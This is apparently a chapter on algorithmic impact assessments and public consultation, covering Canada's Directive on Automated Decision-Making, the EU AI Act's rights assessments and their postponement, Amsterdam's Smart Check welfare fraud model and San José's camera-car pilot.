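Cleared representatives would have been most useful for checking Q, the central figure in the Diablo Canyon dispute. French works councils and their experts have a similar arrangement for confidential documents. Using cleared representatives suits a public project with some secret details, but it would have worked badly at West Loch, where the secret was whether the project existed. If a cleared lawyer had read the Navy's files and then dropped the case, people would have guessed that there were no nuclear weapons there.

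## Algorithmic impact assessments in Canada and the European Union

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute, a New York research body that studies the social effects of AI, proposed a version of environmental review for software. It called for public agencies to assess how an automated system would affect people, and to hear from those people, before committing to use it. Canada now requires federal departments to assess the systems they use in decisions about people, and the European Union's AI Act requires a different kind of assessment. Both left out most of the public participation that the report proposed.

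### The original proposal

Under AI Now's plan, an agency would take these steps in order:

1. It publishes its definition of an automated decision system.
2. It discloses each system it has or wants, with the purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable.
3. It assesses the system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with them.
4. It sets out how outside researchers will be able to examine the system once it is running.
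5. It invites public comments and answers outstanding questions.
6. People can challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

The agency would make its disclosures before finalising the decision to use the system. Reisman and colleagues chose this point because the public and elected officials can still push back, and the agency can still negotiate changes to the contract. The proposal covered any system, however the agency got it, because agencies don't acquire every system through an ordinary purchase. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. When the platform's existence became public, the mayor's office declined to renew the agreement.

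European data protection law already required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data, but Reisman and colleagues pointed out that it did not require them to publish the results or give outside researchers access.

According to the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, an impact assessment is worthwhile under three conditions. The project's effects must be uncertain and hard to measure. Its developers must know the most about those effects but have too little incentive to study them. The public must have no other way to learn about them. The last condition holds for a benefits applicant, who cannot see how often a fraud score is wrong about other people. It did not hold at Commonwealth Bank, where staff could check a claim about call volumes against their own overtime.

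Selbst distinguishes two goals of impact assessments. The first is to make developers think about harm early, while the system is still easy to change. He expects this to work only in organisations that already feel some social obligation. The second is to record what developers decided and why. He thinks this record could justify the assessments even if companies only want to comply, because lawmakers need the information to write better rules later.

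*Assembling Accountability*, a report by the research institute Data & Society, compared impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights and identified ten components that they all share: a source of legitimacy, the actors and the forum they answer to, an event that triggers the assessment, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, the impacts they measure, and harms and redress. None of the algorithmic assessments that governments had proposed or adopted dealt adequately with all ten.

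The difference between an impact and a harm is the most useful part of this list. If a hiring algorithm makes more mistakes about women than men, the gap in error rates is an impact that an assessor can measure, and the harm is that women unfairly lose jobs. An assessor who records only error rates will miss some harms. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it misidentifies someone, but it can also discourage people from joining a protest even when it makes no mistakes.

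### How Canada turns answers into a level

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the Canadian government is run, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the tax agency or national security systems.

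In Canada, a pilot counts if its results help to decide real people's cases. This settles in advance a question that French judges have had to answer case by case. The situation is different for companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that Canada still has no general AI law, although a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 would impose some duties on organisations that automate decisions.

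A department assesses its own system by filling in an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final score S is:

S = 0.85R if M is at least 61.6 (80 per cent of 77), and S = R otherwise

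The department divides S by 169 to get a percentage. A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high). A system with 48 risk points is at 28 per cent, which is Level II. With enough mitigation points, its S falls to 40.8, or 24 per cent, which is Level I.

Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the reduction by earning the other 67. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it makes a system look safer when the department can't answer a risk question. By contrast, the 1986 American rule on missing information required agencies to disclose what they did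 not know.

The level determines what the department must do next. These are some of the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | Notice, plus published documentation on the system |
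| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The government has since amended the directive, and The Button Newsletter gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for bringing existing systems into line.

Expert review is the main outside check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to begin by checking the department's answers and confirming the impact level. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. It must publish their report before launch, or a summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. The guide recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review "where possible". Systems rated Level I, the lowest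 level, are not reviewed, so there is no reviewer who could catch a department's mistake in choosing that level.

Publication also comes late. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, but they have to publish only the final version on the government's open data portal. The first version, which they can keep private, would suit the early consultation that the Gunning principles require in England. The directive also does not provide for a public comment period after the final version appears.

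### An assessment of a benefits model

Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, such as an employer's record of someone's work, an official recalculates what the person should have received. This leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year, and led to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the programme can close claims with no predicted change.

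Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model 30 risk points and places it in Level I. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* gives the release date as 16 April 2024. The department now lists the model among the systems it uses.

The most promising objection concerns accuracy. The department puts the model's accuracy in identifying claims that need no change at 90 per cent. This could mean that it finds 90 per cent of the claims that would not change, or that 90 per cent of the claims it labels "no change" really would not have changed. Only the second figure tells a claimant how often the programme might close a claim by mistake. On that reading, the number of people who lose money they were owed is

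U = C × (1 − p) × u

where C is the number of claims the programme closes on the model's prediction, p is the share it was right to close, and u is the share of the mistakes that were underpayments. If it closed 100,000 claims, p were 0.9 and half the mistakes were underpayments, 5,000 people would be short of money. Those figures for C and u are invented, because the department published neither. It did identify this kind of mistake as the worst case, but it still rated the likely effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact".

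A reader could find other objections in the answers:

- The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although most people claim this benefit because they have lost their jobs.
- It consulted five groups inside government, including its lawyers and communications staff, and nobody outside.
- It had not carried out a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, the government's standard check on how a policy affects different groups.
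- It said it had considered alternatives without automation, but did not name any.

The department said it preferred automation because it would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. It repeated this answer word for word for five other questions, including two that asked why the system would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A claimants' group could fairly say that the department had not answered those two questions.

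The group would have more trouble showing that the model treats some claimants worse than others. The department has documented how it tests its data for bias but has not published the documents. It checks a random sample of "no change" claims by hand but does not report how many it finds to be wrong. It also does not report how often officers make the same mistakes, or how long an underpaid person would wait without the model. The missing information could also support the system, because prioritizing the claims that matter might get money to underpaid people sooner, even with some errors.

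The department says claimants can challenge the decision, and an officer will do the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file. But Level I requires no notice, and the system cannot produce reasons, so a claimant whose claim the programme has closed as unchanged may never learn that there was a decision to ask about.

### The register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI across federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 institutions. They counted features such as each system's users, developer, status and use of personal information. They also coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that considers how a system relates to officials' judgement, the institution's procedures, and the algorithm's own data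 and uncertainty. One researcher did the first round of coding and the others refined it through discussion, without calculating how often they agreed.

Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the systems in the register were for internal use and about a quarter of entries did not specify their data sources. Some entries described a system as a pilot or experiment. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, or did not mention possible errors even where the task was to classify people or documents. Entries seldom explained how staff learned to interpret the results or what they did when the system was wrong. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability" because it presents AI systems as reliable tools rather than as decisions open to challenge.

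The conclusion is fair for the register on its own. The fields the paper lists include a system's purpose, capabilities, data, vendor and intended results, but not its error rate, the alternatives or a way to object. Because the paper covers only how departments describe their systems, its findings cannot show how well the systems work or whether officials correct mistakes. It may also undervalue the register's inclusion of systems still in development, which made up about 44 per cent of the entries, or roughly 180 systems. A union or claimants' group that finds one of those entries learns about the system while the department can still change it, and earlier than it would see a final impact assessment.

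Such a group lacks a right it can invoke. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can use. They read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. That state's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but by its own terms creates no enforceable right. The US federal government has required agencies to list their AI systems since 2020. In 2024 it also required them to notify people and let them opt out. It dropped both requirements in April 2025 but kept the lists, perhaps because they require so little of agencies.

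Canada's directive also mainly imposes duties on departments. If a department ignores it, the Treasury Board can impose any measure allowed under the law on government finances. The last step in AI Now's plan was a procedure for demanding a better assessment, but the directive does not give claimants one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use one. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. The deployer must describe:

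- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The benefits applicant would learn far more from this than from a press release. But the list does not expressly include error rates or alternatives, so a deployer could complete it without explaining why it needs the system.

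The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, of the results. It does not have to wait for approval, and the notification does not make the assessment public. Claimants cannot correct a false assumption in an assessment they have not seen. The Act also requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A journalist who wanted the full assessment would have to try national freedom of information law.

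Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the rights assessment. Most of the database is open to anyone, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Private deployers do not have to register. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, discuss a similar plan in a US bill to publish summaries of company assessments, and see difficulty in deciding what to include and how to make it understandable. In the EU, the authority using the system writes the summary and may well leave out the information that would most help someone contest the system.

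*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week period in which equality bodies and consumer agencies can comment on an assessment. The European Parliament proposed this in 2023, but Article 27 of the EU AI Act as adopted does not include it. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Kaminski and Malgieri found similar wording in many such laws. Amsterdam and San José have involved residents more than the Act requires.

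Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must separately inform affected workers and their representatives under Article 26(7) that they will be subject to it. The article does not require employers to consult them or tell them how well the system performs. In France this adds little to the works council's existing rights, but in a workplace without a council it could give employees their first warning.

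Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies after a deployer has used a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help them appeal, but it would not help them contest the deployment, because they receive it only after a decision and it concerns their own case.

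### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley, and came into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028.

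The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 26 and 27 are in the third section, so employers and public bodies do not yet have to comply with them. The database and the right to an explanation are in other parts of the Act, so they may formally have applied since August. But they concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the section that defines "high-risk". Anyone who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today could expect the deployer to argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

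| Duty | Who gets the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights assessment (Article 27) | The regulator | Postponed to December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Notice of AI at work (Article 26(7)) | Affected workers and their representatives | Postponed to December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Registration by public authorities (Articles 49 and 71) | The public, except for policing, migration and border control | Unclear, and probably of little use before December 2027 |
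| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The person affected, on request | Unclear, for the same reason |

A benefits office in the EU could therefore introduce a fraud score this winter without writing an Article 27 assessment. Data protection law would still apply, including the right to contest certain automated decisions. The parts of the AI Act already in force help the applicant less. They prohibit some practices and regulate the developers of general-purpose models.

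Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also objects to the postponement, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That may be true for companies, which will face the same duties later, but people whom these systems will score before December 2027 lose 16 months in which a public body would have had to identify them as an affected group and describe the risks to them.

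Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could eventually help affected people, because developers and deployers often need such data to calculate error rates by group. However, Article 27 does not expressly require them to publish the results.

### Checklists and records

Both systems can be criticised for letting organisations assess themselves. Data & Society warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics", and the Employment Insurance assessment shows how this can go wrong. The department chose the answers that produced a low score, and because the score was low, no expert had to check them. It met the duty to publish by pasting in the same paragraph six times.

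A checklist can also do harm by making a weak review look thorough. An official who sees "Level I" may assume that someone has tested the claim that the system has little impact. An applicant in Canada usually has only the department's own account, whereas residents in the Methow Valley could compare the Forest Service's forecast with a competing one from another public body.

The best defence of self-assessment is that it creates a record, which is Selbst's second goal. Because the department had to fill in the form, the public knows that the department has bias-testing documents, consulted nobody outside government, and logs which model version contributed to each decision. A journalist can request the documents by name, and a lawyer whose client was underpaid can ask for the log. Without the form, neither would have known what to ask for. Participants in the referendum study by Schmude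 and colleagues had a similar difficulty.

Politicians can use the records too. In December 2023 the immigration department answered a formal parliamentary question about its compliance with the directive. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists published assessments with their dates and levels. The department had given Level II, "moderate impact", to a tool that sorts visa applications from abroad and to tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees. Anyone who considers a refugee's application high-stakes can now ask how the department chose that level.

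The directive also helps with the problem Idaho's Medicaid recipients faced when the state claimed its formula as a trade secret. Under the 2023 text, a department that licenses a vendor's system must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. The right belongs to the government, not the claimant, but a department that holds it would find it much harder to tell a judge that it cannot examine its own software.

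This defence is stronger for Canada than for the EU, where the full record goes to a regulator and outsiders may not learn enough to ask for it. It also applies mainly to what assessments can do after launch. A court or newspaper that obtains the bias tests two years later may help people recover money the system underpaid them, but by then the department has bought the system, trained its staff and used it to clear its backlog. Canada could address this at little cost by publishing the first version of each assessment, which departments are already supposed to complete at the start of the design phase, and allowing a month for comments. In the Employment Insurance case, a claimants' organization could then have asked for error rates by group while the department was still designing the tests.

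## Amsterdam and San José: consulting people before a city system goes live

Amsterdam showed a planned scoring system to outsiders while officials could still change it, which Canada's directive does not require. In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, to a committee that included benefit recipients. The committee told the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months, tried the model on real applicants and then abandoned it.

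In San José, California, researchers were asking residents about a camera system when a newspaper reported that the city was training it to recognise people living in their cars. The city then dropped that use. The groups consulted in Amsterdam and San José could only advise, and their advice had different effects.

### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and this can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

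Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. Recipients have to repay any money they should not have received, and the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also knew that a national algorithm had helped to produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents claiming childcare benefits, a scandal over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

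Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs fairly easily. It used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets, past benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It gave each application a risk score and marked anything above 0.56 for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

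The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was also partly a matter of opinion. If caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn the same mistake.

### What the Participation Council saw and rejected

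The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients or represented interest groups, and advised the city on work and income. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the Smart Check team gave the council an in-depth presentation on the model's purpose, its data and variables, a bias analysis, and how the work of assessing applications would change. Members asked questions and then took time to deliberate. Two more meetings followed.

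That is much more than most people in the earlier cases received. But the council had to judge the model before the most useful results existed. The city's analysts first ran it on recent applications in May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice.

The council advised the city in March 2022 to stop, for three reasons:

- The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
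- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. The city's figures are roughly consistent with this. If caseworkers flag 7 per cent of applicants for investigation and more than half of those investigations find nothing, the city finds a problem with fewer than 3.5 per cent of applicants. So for every 1,000 applicants the model scored, the existing process would have found nothing against at least 965.

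The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The team used some of the council's advice, cutting the number of variables and removing those that might lead to discrimination, including age. But it did not stop the project, and the council withdrew from the process after six months.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right that no version would have satisfied it. But the argument about proportionality rested on how few applications were fraudulent, which a better model would not have changed.

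### Testing the model for bias

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained results by group and published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
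| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged people who had nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The figures imply that around half the people in this data had something worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The gaps between the groups therefore matter more than the levels themselves. The third row is the product of the two above it (for non-Dutch applicants, 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.1768).

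The same model can look biased in either direction, depending on the measure. It was harder on Dutch people by the measure in the second row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake, but harder on everyone else by the other three. If the groups really differ in how often their applications have problems, no adjustment can close all these gaps.

The city chose the third row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but an applicant who has filled in her form correctly would probably care more about the fourth row. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be victims of a mistake on the city's measure, and about 70 per cent more likely on hers. A city that published only its preferred measure could be honest and still make the problem look less than half as large.

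The test also found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western nationals whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose applications had not, and less weight to the other two groups. The retrained model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

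The correction substantially increased the gap in the second row, left the bias against men in place, and widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city did not know about the gap for parents because its bias analysis had never compared people with and without children. Lighthouse Reports found it after the project had ended. If the city had asked the Participation Council which groups to test, someone might well have mentioned parents, since one member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

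### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In spring 2023 the city listed Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes the types of data the model used and the human checks that followed a flag. It also says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses applications better than staff do, but it gives no error rate for either claim. Both claims were still in the entry in September 2025, though the model's status was "out of use", and a resident who looked it up would not learn why the city had dropped it.

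Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications that spring and summer. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

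Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

The city's evaluation was more favorable. It found that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts differ even on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, and without that comparison it is hard to be confident which method did better.

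"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result, because a gap of 22 per cent can mean very few people. If equal numbers of men and women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of them, the gap would be 44 women against 36 men, which chance could easily produce. This invented example shows why a pilot of this size might not settle the question.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later told councillors he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. They discussed the evaluation in a technical session in March 2024 and endorsed his decision on 17 April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

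### Objections to performance and objections to purpose

Some objections to Smart Check were about how well it worked, and others were about whether the city should make people who ask for help with the rent pass a fraud check by a statistical model at all. Test results could answer only the first kind.

| Objection | Could test results answer it? | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags some groups more than others | Yes, if they cover the right groups | Tested the model, retrained it and tested it again |
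| It counts age against people | No, but the city could remove the variable | Removed it |
| It processes everyone's data to find a few irregular cases | Only partly, because they do not show how much privacy a detected case is worth | Took more care with the data and carried on |
| Elected councillors have not agreed to it | No | Told them in the month the pilot was due to start |
| The city should not judge people by predictions from others' past behaviour | No | Carried on |

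Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems, made both kinds of objection. He warned that retraining the model to treat migrants fairly overall could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city could at least run more tests to look for them. He also doubted that it was legitimate to use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens would do in future. In early November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because unequal treatment was an inevitable risk and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify it.

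The objection to the model's performance stopped Smart Check. The Participation Council had rejected the model's purpose in March 2022, but the city kept working on it for another 20 months. Groot Wassink ended the project within weeks of De Zwart's advice, saying the city could not rule out discrimination.

Still, the objections to the system's purpose probably helped set the standard that the model failed to meet. Under less pressure, the alderman could have read the same inconclusive evaluation as permission to continue for a year. He told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm.

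Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, had a good reply to its critics. He called dropping Smart Check "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Most of De Zwart's argument about layered, hidden biases also applies to caseworkers, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on them. Van der Vliet did not dispute this, and said her group had always maintained that the existing system discriminated.

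She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that had fallen behind the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A comparison between Smart Check and caseworkers could not include such options, because it covered only ways of choosing whom to investigate.

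Safeguards added later may not persuade people who object to a system's purpose. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which even a right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly, and those affected still fundamentally rejected it.

### San José's camera car

In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to find out whether cameras and object-recognition software could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking rule. The city invited companies to mount cameras on a municipal car, which began driving through District 10 that December. The companies used the footage to train their software to detect potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles with people living in them. The Guardian's *San Jose's AI searches the unhoused* (2024), based on interviews and public records requests, reports that experts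 believed the experiment was the first of its kind in the United States.

The city's digital privacy office had expected concern. It was already working with Data & Society, whose Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab was holding discussions with community organisations while the pilot ran. The lab wanted their views to inform the pilot's findings before the city adopted the technology more widely. Young and Kneese (2025) describe the process from the lab's side in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Many of the residents the lab heard from worked for immigrant rights. The city contacted organisations that represent homeless people.

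Young and Kneese report what residents asked but do not describe the material they saw. Residents mainly wanted to know what the technology was for. The city might use it to enforce rules, improve public safety or connect people with services, and residents feared it would penalise people who lived in vehicles. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents, long waiting lists for shelter and the shortage of affordable housing, which were among the reasons people lived in vehicles.

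Their confusion about the purpose was reasonable. According to Government Technology, the city council had asked about parking enforcement, while officials told reporters they hoped to help homeless people find services and housing. The same image of a parked camper van could lead the city to send an outreach worker or a tow truck. Residents needed a commitment about who would receive the detections and what those people could do with them, because no description of the software would have told them which response to expect.

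In April 2024 Governing reported that the software had correctly recognised inhabited cars only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. One company's software looked for signs such as litter on the road, rows of parked camper vans or a coffee maker on a dashboard. An executive at the company expected the results to improve as the software analysed thousands more images.

A lower error rate would have met at least some of the concerns of Smart Check's critics, but a more accurate detector might have worried critics in San José more. If the city meant to tow vehicles that people were living in, software that found 90 per cent of them would do more harm than software that found 10 per cent, even though it would look better in an assessment that reported only accuracy.

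### The newspaper story

The Guardian published its story in March 2024, while the assessment was still under way. Local outreach workers told the paper that they had not known about the pilot, although the city had been in contact with homeless organisations. The advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative called the project dystopian. City staff told the news outlet SFGate that they would reassess the project.

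The city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but was more successful in getting the city to respond. This is fairly credible, since they were describing the limits of their own lab's work. The assessment, unlike the article, gave the city another use for the cameras, because the sessions had shown that road safety was a priority for residents.

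City staff told the researchers that a public or earlier assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. It might have prevented the outreach workers' surprise, but earlier notice is less likely to have calmed people who objected to the city searching for inhabited cars at all.

The narrower project continued. The City of San José published the results in *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, and Cities Today's *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot* describes webinars, online surveys and in-person outreach about the project. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite writes that residents could give their views on the list of objects to detect. The decision about what to detect had caused the trouble in 2024. In a data-use policy, the city promises consultation before and after piloting.

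### What the toolkit tells officials to disclose

In May 2026 the lab published guidance based on its work in San José and two other pilots, one on support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and one with a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society produced its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, for staff who are considering or already piloting an AI system. The toolkit advises them to ask for public input while defining the problem, when seeking information from vendors, and when running and evaluating a pilot.

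Data & Society's *Outreach Plan* recommends that officials name the specific system and ask "whether and how" to use it. They should identify the technique behind it, such as risk scoring or facial recognition, and search for evidence that this technique works less well for some groups. When they invite an organisation to take part, they should explain the project's goals and the expected time commitment. Each group gets a 90-minute introduction to AI and a separate session with a presentation of at least ten minutes about the system, followed by an hour of discussion. The toolkit recommends that officials then publish a report and share it with participants.

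The toolkit's method does not measure a system's effects and leaves performance tests to other assessments. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants in all three pilots could challenge a system's premise without technical expertise in AI, and raised risks that a technical audit would miss. Amsterdam's Participation Council likewise reached its conclusion without knowing the model's error rates. But conversations alone are not enough, because nobody on the council could have discovered through discussion that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities.

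More seriously, neither the outreach plan nor Data & Society's *Start Here*, an earlier version of the guidance, tells staff to say before a pilot what result would make them drop the system. *Start Here* tells them to ask afterward whether they have proof that full deployment is worth it. Amsterdam had at least set a condition about discrimination, and the alderman could judge the model against it.

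Staff who want to consult people may first have to persuade their managers. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives them talking points, some based on democratic principles and others on the agency's budget or public image. After what happened in San José, the points about public image may be the most persuasive.

### Timing, support and power

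Amsterdam's consultation with recipients came earlier than San José's discussions. Its team met the Participation Council about two years into the design, but well over a year before the model scored a live application, so the team could still remove variables easily. In San José, the discussions overlapped with the pilot, and the companies were already training their software on footage of people's vehicles. Both cities were slower to inform others with a stake in the decision. Amsterdam's elected councillors and San José's outreach workers learned about the projects when the work was already well advanced.

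The Participation Council was a standing body whose members knew the benefits system and had time to deliberate. But it depended on the project team for technical information, and the city's account mentions no expert working for the council. A French works council in that position could have appointed one largely at the employer's expense. In San José, outside researchers ran the discussions and recorded residents' concerns.

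Neither the city's account of Smart Check nor Young and Kneese's essay says whether participants received any money. The 2026 toolkit recommends a fee for each community organisation, gift cards for participants, trained interpreters, childcare, food and an accessible venue. This support costs little compared with the €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on its model, and it allows a parent with an evening shift or limited English to attend.

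Neither group could block a system. The Participation Council's advice led to changes in the model, but when it rejected the whole project, its only option was to leave. It then had no part in the later bias tests or the pilot. San José's residents depended on staff to pass on their concerns, and Young and Kneese now recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers.

They also suggest working with journalists, but acknowledge that a city may be less willing to cooperate with assessors who might brief the press, and assessors often need that cooperation to examine a system. In both cities, reporters obtained important evidence through public records requests, which depend less on the city's goodwill.

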